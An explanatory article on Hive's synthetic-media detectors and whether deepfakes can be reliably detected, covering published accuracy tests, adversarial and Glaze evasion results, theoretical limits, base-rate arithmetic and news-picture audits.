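# Hive and the debate over whether synthetic media can be reliably detected

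## What Hive sells and what it says about detection

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has made or substantially altered. Deepfakes are synthetic media that imitate a real person, such as a phone call to voters in a politician's cloned voice. Most synthetic media were easy to spot in the early 2020s, but no longer are because generators have improved. Dozens of services now offer to judge whether a file is synthetic, including one run by Hive, a San Francisco company. Its chief executive, Kevin Guo, presents detection as a workable defence for platforms and governments. Critics answer that people who want to deceive can get past a detector, and that false alarms outnumber true ones when fakes are rare. Some would rather record where a file came from than guess afterwards whether it is synthetic.

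### The company

Guo founded Hive with Dmitriy Karpman, its chief technology officer, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. According to YesPress, the two met as Stanford undergraduates and began with a consumer app in 2013. The business that lasted was content moderation software, which screens what users upload to a platform for pornography, violence and hate speech. The models behind it need many human-labelled examples, and Hive recruited a large distributed workforce to label them. In an early product announcement, Hive claimed that its model for sexual content was 97% accurate and its violence model 95%, compared with roughly 80% for typical outsourced moderators.

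Hive later began selling detection of AI-made content to the same sort of customer. In December 2024 it named Reddit, Zynga, Midjourney, Runway, BlueSky and Truth Social among its clients. Midjourney makes an image generator and Runway a video generator, so some of Hive's customers produce the kind of material its detectors are meant to catch. Hive did not specify which products each client buys. Hive itself also offers image and video generation, according to its current product list. In early 2026 the company added a drag-and-drop application for teams without programmers. It has since renamed itself Deploy, "an intelligence infrastructure platform", but its pages about detection still carry the old name.

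Hive uses "deepfake" more narrowly than most people do. In announcing a defence contract, Hive (2024) used the word only for a real image or video in which someone has swapped a face, and used "AI-generated" for files that a generator probably created. Separate models handle the two categories. A wholly generated video of a president is a deepfake in the ordinary sense, but Hive's AI-generated model handles it. Anyone reading an accuracy figure for "Hive" therefore needs to know which model produced it.

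### How a passive detector works

All of these products are passive detectors, which are classifiers that judge a file from its content alone, without relying on any mark added beforehand. The main alternatives are watermarks and signed records of origin, and Hive starts its case for passive detection by pointing out how easily files lose them.

The method depends on generators leaving traces. Hive's blog post *Why Watermarks Are No Longer The Sole Trusted Source* (2026) explains that each generator has a specific architecture and that the generation process leaves patterns in the output, even when the picture looks realistic. Images from the same model tend to share these patterns, which are separate from familiar giveaways such as six-fingered hands and may be invisible to a viewer.

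To find these signals, engineers collect large numbers of authentic and AI-generated files and label each one. During training, the model processes the files, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to move its output towards the correct label. Nobody specifies what the signals are. The labels have to be right, which is hard to ensure. Hive's *Choosing the Right Approach to AI Detection* (2026), a pitch to companies that might otherwise build their own detector, warns that teams often cannot tell whether existing content is authentic, that they may have to generate large volumes of synthetic examples across many models and services, and that a small number of mislabelled samples can affect performance.

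Once trained, the model gives each new file a score between 0 and 1 for each class. A higher score for "AI-generated" means the file more closely resembles the synthetic examples. Hive's audio model scores every ten seconds of sound, and its text model scores every 1,024 characters as well as the whole passage. For images and video, the software also estimates which generator made the file. An older Hive product page lists two dozen possible sources, from DALL-E and Midjourney to Sora and Hive's own generator, plus a class called "Other". Hive adds new generators as they become popular. Until Hive adds a generator, the software can at best flag its output as AI-generated and classify it as "Other".

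To turn a score into a verdict, Hive's customer must choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a file as AI-generated. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that the detector calls AI-generated, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-generated items that it calls authentic.

Suppose a detector scores eight pictures. The four authentic photographs get 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70, and the four generated images get 0.40, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99. The errors at three possible thresholds are these:

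| Threshold | Authentic photographs flagged | False positive rate | Generated images missed | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

At thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90, the detector classifies six out of eight pictures correctly, an accuracy of 75% in both cases. But at 0.90 it flags no real photographs and misses half the fakes. This difference isn't visible in a single accuracy figure, which is a reason to want both error rates from anyone who advertises one.

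Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random authentic item. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The eight pictures make sixteen pairs of one fake and one photograph. The fake scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the 0.40 fake with the 0.70 photograph, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 94%.

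That is a good figure, but it can mislead. If routine processing, such as a platform's compression of uploads, cut every score in half, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. But all four fakes would fall below 0.50, and a customer who had fixed the threshold there would catch none of them. AUROC measures how well a detector could separate the two groups if the threshold were set well for the files at hand, not how it performs at the threshold a customer actually uses.

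### What Hive has claimed

Guo made his most general claim in December 2024, when he told MIT Technology Review that "every image generated by one of these generators has that sort of pattern" and that one can find it "if you know where to look for it". Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive* repeated the remark. The condition about knowing where to look matters because a given detector may not have learned the pattern, even if it exists in every image a generator makes, and editing an image after generation may weaken it.

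In a January 2026 post, Hive goes further on both points. It says that training on a wide mix of generators lets its systems recognise output from unfamiliar ones "even before we have explicitly trained on those specific models", and that detection still works on edited or re-uploaded files. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on deepfake detection, is more doubtful about unfamiliar material. He told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in May 2025 that detectors go "out of date" when their training data did not include newer kinds of material.

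The two positions are closer than they look, because Hive also says detectors need regular retraining. Its main argument against in-house systems in the September 2026 post is that new generators keep appearing, models need current data, and training sets may need to grow to cope with attempts at evasion. These demands apply equally to Hive's own models. The most likely reading is that a detector works to some degree on new generators, but how well and for how long must be measured for each one.

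In April 2025, Guo presented Hive's detection as a kind of antivirus in slides for California's Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that oversees campaign finance and political ethics. In *The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content*, Guo (2025) told the commission that it was becoming harder to know what is real and that "new tools are required to detect the 'imperceptible'". The comparison may be more apt than he intended. Antivirus software is useful, and nearly everyone runs it, but it needs constant updates and works best on threats that resemble ones already on file, and people who write viruses test their work against it. The comparison therefore makes a fairly modest claim for detection. In the same slides, Guo quoted a stronger claim, "Hive is the clear winner", from a 2024 University of Chicago study that compared Hive's image detector with competitors and human experts.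 Ranking first doesn't by itself show how good the detector is.

A slogan on Hive Moderation's website is bolder still: "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it." *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) article in which Lyu appears, quotes the slogan and a promise of "human-level accuracy" as examples of the trade's optimism. CJR describes Hive Moderation as a tool for monitoring crowdsourced content, so "it" may refer to content moderation in general, where matching a human moderator is a natural goal. Human-level accuracy would be an odd goal for detecting synthetic media, given Guo's view that the human eye is no longer enough. The slogan is therefore weak evidence that Hive considers AI detection in particular a solved problem.

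Guo himself has said something close to the opposite about the long run. According to Semafor's *AI deepfakes should be a top concern for global intelligence agencies* (2024), he conceded at a summit in Washington on 24 October 2024 that detection will become nearly impossible once the public has access to artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that reasons as well as people do. He thought this unlikely in the immediate future. The article also reports his warnings that synthetic media are a serious concern for every government and that a single item can move markets (a false image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in stocks in 2023). He said more regulation would help.

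Guo, who heads Hive, expects its detection method to stop working eventually because such models would have "the full range of human creativity" and could make content that nobody can identify. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim about patterns. If a generator's traces come from its architecture, more inventive subject matter would not by itself remove them. A model would have to produce images whose fine statistics match those of camera images, and Guo may have had that in mind.

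Guo also has a commercial interest in the warnings. In April 2025 Hive endorsed two American bills, the NO FAKES Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The second requires platforms to deal with nonconsensual intimate imagery, and its requirements for them took effect on 19 May 2026, as Hive reminded its readers. Such requirements create demand for software that screens uploads. Guo could still be right about the danger, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for independent measurements.

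### The Pentagon contract

The most prominent outside endorsement of Hive is a contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military. The unit asked for proposals in June 2024. Pentagon researchers had been building their own detection tools since at least 2019, but a spokesperson told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the unit now wanted to buy because the commercial market had matured enough to be worth exploring. The unit said it was worried that adversaries use deepfakes for deception, fraud and disinformation. The upcoming election was not the motive, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake-detection technology* (2024).

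On 5 December 2024 the unit announced that it would spend $2.4 million over two years on a prototype from Hive. It had picked Hive from 36 firms, as Biometric Update reported; Guo later put the number of competing solutions at 35, which agrees if Hive was the thirty-sixth. (Some coverage named the wrong company. Perez, in *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech*, and Smith (2024), in *DOD Selects Hive to Prototype Deepfake Detection, Attribution Tech*, both gave the award to a London smart-home firm that is also called Hive.)

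Hive supplied five models. One is for AI-generated images and video, another is for AI-generated audio, and two more are for swapped faces in images and in video. The fifth, for "liveness", determines whether a face belongs to the scene itself or appears on a screen or painting within it. All of them run offline on the customer's premises, so intelligence analysts do not have to send sensitive material to Hive's servers. If Lyu is right about ageing, this is also a drawback, because an offline copy reflects only the training it had when it shipped until someone installs a newer version.

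The contract shows that a buyer with technical staff chose Hive from three dozen candidates, but it does not supply an error rate. Even the unit's project manager, Captain Anthony Bustamante, spoke of a prototype that "has the potential" to help the department detect AI deception at scale. Hive called the contract an "initial" one, and its two years, counted from the announcement, end in December 2026. No report of an extension has appeared, nor have any test results. Hive's web page for government clients, *AI solutions for U.S. Government Agencies*, still advertises the partnership but gives no performance figures from it.

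### Three questions inside "reliable"

Much of the argument over Hive comes from people using the word "reliable" for different things.

A platform that screens millions of uploads a day mostly wants to know how accurate a detector is on the pictures and clips people ordinarily post. These have usually been resized and compressed, and the synthetic ones come from whichever generators are popular at the time. The two error rates are the right measure of this accuracy, provided that the test files resemble the platform's uploads. Most of Hive's public claims are about accuracy on ordinary files of this kind.

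Good results on ordinary files do not guarantee accuracy against someone who is trying to evade the detector. A forger needs only one version of a fake that scores below the threshold, and can keep altering the file until one does. Hive offers a public demonstration of its detector, which is convenient for journalists but also lets a forger check a fake before releasing it. Lyu told CJR that bad actors may always find a way around detection, and that the aim is to "raise the bar" so that a few clicks are no longer enough to fool millions of people.

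An editor checking a single photograph on deadline has to decide how far to trust one score. The chance that the picture is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the pictures the editor checks, so a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance. Where fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the files it flags. Emmanuelle Saliba, a former ABC journalist who now works for GetReal, which also sells detection software, described her company's product to CJR as one "layer of confirmation" among the several that a newsroom uses.

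## How accurate Hive's detector is, and how altered images defeat it

Critics of detection usually call it an arms race. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. A detector learns the traces of the generators in its training data.
2. New generators leave different traces, or fainter ones.
3. Anyone who wants to evade a detector can alter a file until the traces no longer register.
4. Therefore a detector's present accuracy will not last.

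The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Hive retrains its models and adds generators to the ones it covers. If it does so quickly enough, accuracy may dip after each new generator is released and then recover. The strength of the argument depends on how far accuracy falls and how easily a forger can alter a file. Three groups of researchers have published relevant measurements of Hive's image detector.

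### Results on unaltered images

The largest test is the University of Chicago study from which Guo took the phrase "Hive is the clear winner". For *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) gathered 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and photography. They used software to caption a sample of the works and gave the captions to five generators, which produced 350 images on similar subjects. They then ran all 630 pictures through Hive and four other detectors. They counted scores below 40% as "human" and above 60% as "AI-generated", and dropped the few in between.

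Hive classified 98.03% of the pictures in the test correctly. It flagged none of the 280 human works, though that sample is too small to show that its true false positive rate is zero. It missed 3.17% of the generated images. Optic, the runner-up, missed only 1.15% but flagged almost a quarter of the human art. Thirteen artists experienced in spotting AI images got 83% right.

But the study tested Hive on art, and Ha and colleagues say in a footnote that they were not trying to tell deepfakes from real photographs. They included photographs as art, not as records of events, and only 40 of the 280 human works were photographs. Guo showed the result to a commission that oversees election campaigns, where a disputed image is more likely to be a blurry phone picture of a candidate than a work of art. Hive may do just as well on such pictures, but the study didn't test any.

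In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) ran 200 pictures through Hive's free web interface. Half came from Synthbuster, a set that pairs ordinary photographs with generated images, and half from Chameleon, a set whose generated images had fooled human viewers. On unaltered pictures, Hive's AUROC was 100% for Synthbuster and 97.8% for Chameleon, an average of 98.9%. Its accuracy at a fixed threshold was lower on Chameleon, at 91%.

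Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report a much worse figure in *RAID*, a benchmark of altered images. In a side experiment, they gave Hive 50 real images and 50 generated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Hive passed all the real images but caught only 60% of the generated ones, before any alteration. Unfamiliar generators can't explain the misses, because the images came from four open models of 2022 and 2023, including Stable Diffusion XL, and Hive had caught every Stable Diffusion XL image in the Chicago study.

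The more likely cause is the files themselves. Eddoubi and colleagues cropped every image to a small square, and the generated images had the same format and compression as the real web images beside them. If the files are the cause, ordinary handling can make Hive much less accurate even when nobody is trying to fool it. The researchers call the result preliminary. With only 50 images, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Even 72% is far below the figure for art.

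### New generators

Hive did worst on Adobe Firefly, the newest of the five generators that Ha and colleagues used. It caught 91% of Firefly's images, compared with 100% of Stable Diffusion XL's. Firefly made a fifth of the generated images but accounted for six of Hive's eleven misses. The researchers guess that Hive had less training data for it. Hive also caught every image from specialised models that other people had adapted from Stable Diffusion XL, so a detector that recognises one model's images may also recognise images from new models adapted from it.

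Detectors also learn things other than a generator's traces. Ha and colleagues trained a research detector called DE-FAKE on Stable Diffusion XL images made from captions of everyday scenes. It was 92% accurate on similar images but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on art from the same generator. Detectors learn whatever separates the real images from the generated ones in their training data, and DE-FAKE had evidently learned some features of the subject matter. A detector's accuracy can therefore collapse even on images from a generator it was trained on.

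The best evidence on current generators comes from tests of published research detectors, which did not include Hive. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and an equal number of real images. They tested 15 detectors as their developers had released them, and most scored close to 50%. The detectors typically failed by labeling nearly every image as real. AIDE, for example, correctly labeled 99.3% of the real images but caught only 0.1% of the generated ones.

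Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the new collection. AIDE's accuracy rose to 87.1%, and a small detector the researchers had designed themselves reached 88.5%, but three of the older detectors stayed below 60%. So the new generators had made the old detectors useless, as the arms-race argument predicts, but mostly by leaving different traces, which the better detectors could learn with retraining. The traces may also be fainter, since even the best detector got more than one image in ten wrong after training on images from the same generators.

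A new generator can be easier to detect than the one before it. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector called B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 60.2% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, and 72.1% on the later GPT-Image-2. Because accuracy can vary this much between generators, Hive's score on the generators of 2024 is a poor guide to its score on those of late 2026. I expect Hive to do better than unmaintained research software because Hive keeps retraining, but I am not basing that on a measurement.

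### Altered images

Ha and colleagues also altered their 350 generated images in several ways and ran them through the detectors again. The table shows the share that Hive and Optic still identified as AI-generated.

| Alteration | Hive | Optic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| Random noise | 88.7% | 52.6% |
| Changes designed to mislead a public image-recognition model | 93.0% | 80.4% |
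| Glaze, medium strength | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Glaze, high strength | 67.6% | 58.0% |

Hive held up well against compression and noise, but it was less accurate on images altered with Glaze, a free tool that artists use to stop AI models from copying their style. Glaze makes slight changes to a picture so that a model mistakes its style for a different one. Its makers did not build it to evade detectors, yet it reduced Hive's accuracy more than changes the researchers had designed to confuse a classifier. Ha and colleagues again attributed this to training data: artists mostly apply Glaze to their own work, so Hive's training data would have included few generated images with Glaze on them. With strong Glaze on every image, Hive missed about a third of the generated images but wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the human works.

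Mavali and colleagues attacked Hive's detector with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a file that cause a detector to give the wrong answer. They had no access to Hive's model, so they designed the changes against four academic detectors and relied on Hive's detector having similar weaknesses. The attack lowered Hive's average AUROC from 98.9% to 76.6%.

The drop is larger in practice than it looks from those two numbers. If a customer sets the threshold so that Hive wrongly flags 5% of authentic pictures, it would catch 99% of the unaltered fakes but only 30% of the altered ones. Hive's team confirmed the results after the researchers disclosed them.

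The attack also worked on real pictures. Mavali and colleagues altered both real and AI-generated images, and on the Chameleon images the main effect was false alarms. At Hive's suggested threshold of 0.9, its detector wrongly flagged about 31% of the altered real pictures. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could therefore circulate an altered copy and cite the detector's result.

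This result has limits. The test covered only 200 pictures, and the strongest changes measurably lowered image quality. Gentler changes left Hive's AUROC at 86.8%. The researchers also didn't check whether the attack on Hive still works after a social network processes the images. They did check this for the four academic detectors, by simulating the resizing and compression that platforms apply. Under the strongest attack, the average AUROC was practically zero, meaning that the detectors ranked nearly every altered fake as more authentic than the altered photographs. Moderate processing raised the average to 1.5% and severe processing raised it to 28.2%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

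In the small test by Eddoubi and colleagues, which also used image changes designed to fool other detectors, Hive's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%, while that of its competitor Sightengine fell from 66% to zero. Hive seems more robust than Sightengine here, although it started from a lower detection rate than in the other two tests.

A forger may not need this expertise. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, found that ordinary commercial AI image editors can retouch a deepfake so that leading detectors accept it while face-recognition services still match the person. This supports the arms-race argument, which depends on alteration being easy. All of these tests used still images, so they don't measure the error rates of Hive's video and audio models.

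### Retraining and sturdier detectors

Hive responds by constantly retraining its detector on more generators, and some evidence suggests this helps. Hive could name nine generators as the source of an image when Ha and colleagues ran their main test, and 27 by April 2024. The researchers also tested a Reddit claim that faintly overlaying a real picture on a generated one would get it past Hive. They tried overlays of increasing strength on 105 images in April 2024 and again in June. Most images needed a heavy overlay before Hive changed its verdict, and Hive was harder to fool overall in June than in April.

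With the faintest overlay, 2.91% of images still got past Hive in April and 3.85% in June. That is three or four images each time, too few for the rise to mean anything. This failure rate is tolerable for a platform that wants to catch most fakes, but not against a forger who keeps trying. The effect also depended on which software did the blending. Ha and colleagues had not expected this, and took it as a sign that small variations in an attack can have large, unpredictable effects on Hive.

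Retraining works best against tricks the defender has seen. Glaze is public, so Hive could add Glazed images to its training data. But a state intelligence service could develop its own alterations, test them privately against detectors and save them for an important occasion. That is a problem for Hive's defence contract, which is meant to counter such adversaries. Ben Zhao, one of the Chicago researchers, wrote with his co-authors that they believe Hive's weakness against adversarial changes will persist, and he does not expect retraining to solve the problem. Siwei Lyu's more modest aim of raising the bar fits the evidence better. Hive makes casual deception harder, but none of the published tests shows that it can stop a patient and well-funded opponent.

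Another defence is to build the detector on features that small changes disturb less. Mavali and colleagues tried this on one of the academic detectors. They replaced the part that turns a picture into numbers with a version that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples, and left the rest of the design unchanged. Under the strongest attack, the original detector's AUROC was close to zero. The two modified detectors reached 68.9% and 75.7% according to the paper's text, or 60.5% and 72.2% according to its table. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but the modified detectors still perform poorly.

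It also reduced performance on unaltered images. The AUROC fell from 91.4% to 88.3% for one version and to 84.4% for the other, which resisted attack better. Whether the added resistance justifies that loss depends on how many of the files a customer checks come from people trying to evade detection. An intelligence agency might accept the loss, but a platform that screens holiday pictures probably would not.

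Adding a human expert involves a similar trade-off. Ha and colleagues paired Hive with one experienced artist per picture and let the more confident of the two decide. On Glazed images, the share of fakes that went undetected fell from 19.7% to 8.8%, with no increase in false alarms. On unaltered images, accuracy dropped from 98% to 92% because the artists sometimes confidently misjudged human work, tending to read a beginner's mistakes as signs of AI.

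Theory suggests that making a detector sturdier limits its accuracy. A sturdy detector must give nearly the same answer for a picture and a slightly noisy copy of it, so it can't rely on any difference between real and generated pictures that the noise would hide. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) proves that such a detector's AUROC cannot be much higher than the AUROC it would get on noisy versions of the same images, and that this limit falls as the detector has to tolerate more noise. In the paper's experiments on two sets of face-swap deepfakes, AUROC fell as the detector became sturdier.

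### A mathematical limit

Some critics go further and argue that reliable detection will become impossible, however well a detector is trained. Their best-known support is a theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023). The theorem is about text, but its mathematics applies to any medium.

The theorem depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated media. For any set of possible files, a random generated file and a random real file each have some chance of falling in it. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all such sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of media are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

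At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of files. The gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate therefore can't be larger than TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, both running from 0 to 1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, whose two short sides each have length 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, so

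AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and one that flags only 1% of real files can catch at most 21% of the fakes. Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that the AUROC bound is tight, meaning that for any distribution of human text, some generator and detector reach it exactly. Guo's forecast that detection will one day be nearly impossible amounts to predicting that TV will approach zero.

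The theorem doesn't give the current value of TV, but it can be used to calculate a minimum from a detector's measured accuracy. Hive's AUROC of 97.8% on the unaltered Chameleon images means TV must be at least 0.79. The generators of 2025 and 2026 are a better test. Ding and colleagues' detector caught 87.3% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real ones, so TV for their collection must be at least 0.77. Both figures are far above 0.2, although they are rough estimates from samples, and some of the difference between real and generated images may come from how the researchers collected them rather than from how the generators work.

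A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small. AIDE's accuracy rose from chance to 87.1% on the same collection of images when only the detector had changed. The attack on Hive doesn't show that TV is small either, because an adversarial perturbation exploits weaknesses in particular detectors and may even make a fake less like a real photograph in ways that a different detector could pick up. Current failures come from what detectors have learned, whereas the limit concerns a future in which real and fake images no longer differ in ways a detector could learn.

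*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the bound to images but rejects the conclusion that detection must become impossible. Chakraborty and colleagues had earlier given the main counterargument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), which is that the bound for a single item loosens when a detector can judge several independent items from one source together. They proved that if the total variation distance for one item is TV, the combined distance for n items is at least 1 − 2e^(−n·TV²/2). If TV is 0.2, the combined distance for a hundred items is at least 0.73, and the upper limit on AUROC rises from 68% to at least 96%.

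According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the number of items needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and authentic items. That distance shrinks as generators improve, and each time it halves, four times as many items are needed. A platform could use this approach to judge an account with hundreds of posts, provided that the posts are independent and either all generated or all authentic, but it doesn't help an editor who has one photograph.

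## False alarms, rare fakes, and what they mean for elections and news

How much an editor should trust a flag depends on the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates and on the base rate, the share of checked items that are AI-generated.

### How rare fakes produce false alarms

If a platform checks a million uploads and 1% are synthetic, there will be 10,000 fakes and 990,000 authentic items. If its detector misses 3.17% of the fakes, as Hive's did in the University of Chicago test, and wrongly flags 1% of the authentic items, it will catch 9,683 fakes and produce 9,900 false alarms, so only 49% of its flags will be right.

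That 49% is the detector's positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged item really is AI-generated. Bayes' rule gives it for any base rate p, detection rate d and false positive rate f:

positive predictive value = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

The numerator is the share of all uploads that are both fake and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. When fakes are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching every fake would raise the figure in the example only from 49% to 50%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave 990 false alarms and raise the figure to 91%.

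Nobody has published Hive's false positive rate precisely enough to choose between those cases. The Chicago researchers saw no false alarms on 280 human works. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)^280, which falls to 5% when f is about 1.1%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. In the example, a rate of 1.1% would make slightly more than half of Hive's flags wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 authentic works without a false alarm, and those works would have to resemble what people actually upload.

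The easiest way for a customer to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, the platform would catch 8,000 fakes with 990 false alarms, and 89% of flags would be right. But it would miss 2,000 fakes instead of 317. This is probably a good trade for a platform that removes flagged posts automatically, since each false alarm takes down a genuine post.

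Or the platform can keep the looser threshold and have people review the flags. Although only 49% of the flags are correct, they are useful for this purpose because reviewers have to check about 20,000 uploads instead of a million. At two minutes each, that would still take 80 people a full working day. The reviewers also need more evidence than the picture itself, since even the experienced artists in the Chicago test made mistakes by eye.

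Newsrooms mostly check items that somebody already doubts, which raises the base rate. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, gives a rough idea of how far. The news agency AFP had debunked more than 500 false claims about that year's Middle East war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them used AI. At a base rate of 20%, a flag from the detector in the example would be right 96% of the time. (The share among everything AFP checked may be lower, because some of the doubted material must have turned out to be true.)

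Fakes are also becoming more common. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of GetReal, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His estimate may include fakes made without AI. Still, a rising share of fakes changes how likely each verdict is to be correct. The table shows this for a detector with the same error rates as before, 3.17% and 1%.

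| Share of checked items that are AI-generated | Chance that a flagged item is AI-generated | Chance that an item passed as authentic is AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 96% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 99% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 22% |

As fakes become more common, the base-rate objection weakens, but "authentic" verdicts become less reliable, which is a problem for an editor who wants to use a detector to confirm that a photograph is real. If half the items were fake, and a detector missed 40% of the fakes, as Hive's did in one small test of cropped images, 29% of the items it passed would be fake.

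### Tests on news pictures

Two news organisations tested detectors on the kind of material journalists handle. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a misinformation watchdog. NewsGuard chose 15 authentic images related to the Iran war, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. It then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each: a light one with better lighting and a blurred background, and a heavy one that changed the meaning, for example by showing a missile sinking a ship.

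They ran all 45 images through Hive and four competitors, using the free or cheapest version of each, and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Lightly retouched images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
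| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |

The article reports Hive's last result both as nine images out of 15, which is 60%, and as 73.33%, which would be eleven. On either figure Hive was cautious, raising no false alarms on untouched images but missing more of the serious manipulations than any tool except Sightengine. Fifteen images is a very small sample, though. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of untouched images on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 15.

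The retouched images are harder to score because AI had altered every one, yet each still showed what the original showed. An editor asking whether the event happened would call Hive's 27% a false alarm rate, while someone asking whether AI had altered the file would call it a poor detection rate. The editor's question matters more for news, and by that standard the earlier arithmetic seems optimistic. If 5% of the authentic uploads in the example had been retouched this way, and Hive flagged 27% of those, the platform would get about 13,000 extra false alarms, more than the total number of fakes.

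The five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. At least 25 of those disagreements must have been over altered images, because the tools made only ten errors in total on the authentic ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much editing makes a picture "AI-generated".

Rawad Baroud, ZeroGPT's chief executive, told Blachez and colleagues that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all trigger false alarms, and that pictures from war zones often have several of these features. The same features may also make people suspicious of a picture. If so, fact-checkers who check only suspicious items raise the share of fakes among the items they check, but they also raise the false positive rate, and the 96% calculated above is too high.

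The New York Times ran a broader test in February 2026. Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reports on more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools caught a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing, but they had more trouble with an image of an invented seaside port. Few could analyse video. The tools that handled audio did better, and Sensity and Resemble.ai identified synthetic audio even after heavy alteration. The tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photographs, including an edited photo of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. The article mostly discusses the tools as a group, so it reveals little about Hive in particular.

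Thompson concluded that a detector can help confirm a suspicion but can't settle whether an item is fake, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. A flag multiplies the odds that the item is fake by d/f, about 97 for the detector in the example. The starting odds depend on what else the editor knows, and a reverse image search, the source's history and a call to someone at the scene can all change them. A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because detectors trained on similar material are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

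Detectors have a clear advantage over fact-checkers in speed. During the war, an X account posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing. According to Chopra, it had 10 million views after 20 hours with no correction attached, and more than 12 million by the time a crowd-sourced note appeared on it. A platform that scanned uploads automatically could have labelled the video before almost anyone saw it, if the detector had recognised it and the platform had been willing to act.

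### The café video and the liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, an advantage for liars that researchers call the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape, for example, can say that AI made the recording. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had the opposite problem when many people refused to believe an authentic video.

Rumours that an Iranian strike had killed Netanyahu were already spreading when he gave a televised address on 12 March. Viewers thought a freeze-frame showed six fingers on one hand. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was part of his palm, but Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users the footage was AI-generated. On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself buying coffee and holding up both hands to show his fingers. Grok called that a deepfake too. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu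 died spread widely on social media*, cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

Grok is a general chatbot, not a purpose-built detector, and chatbots are bad at detecting fakes. In 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked several of them to judge fake election images, video and audio. Most failed, even on images they had generated themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). People still ask chatbots because they are free and already on their screens.

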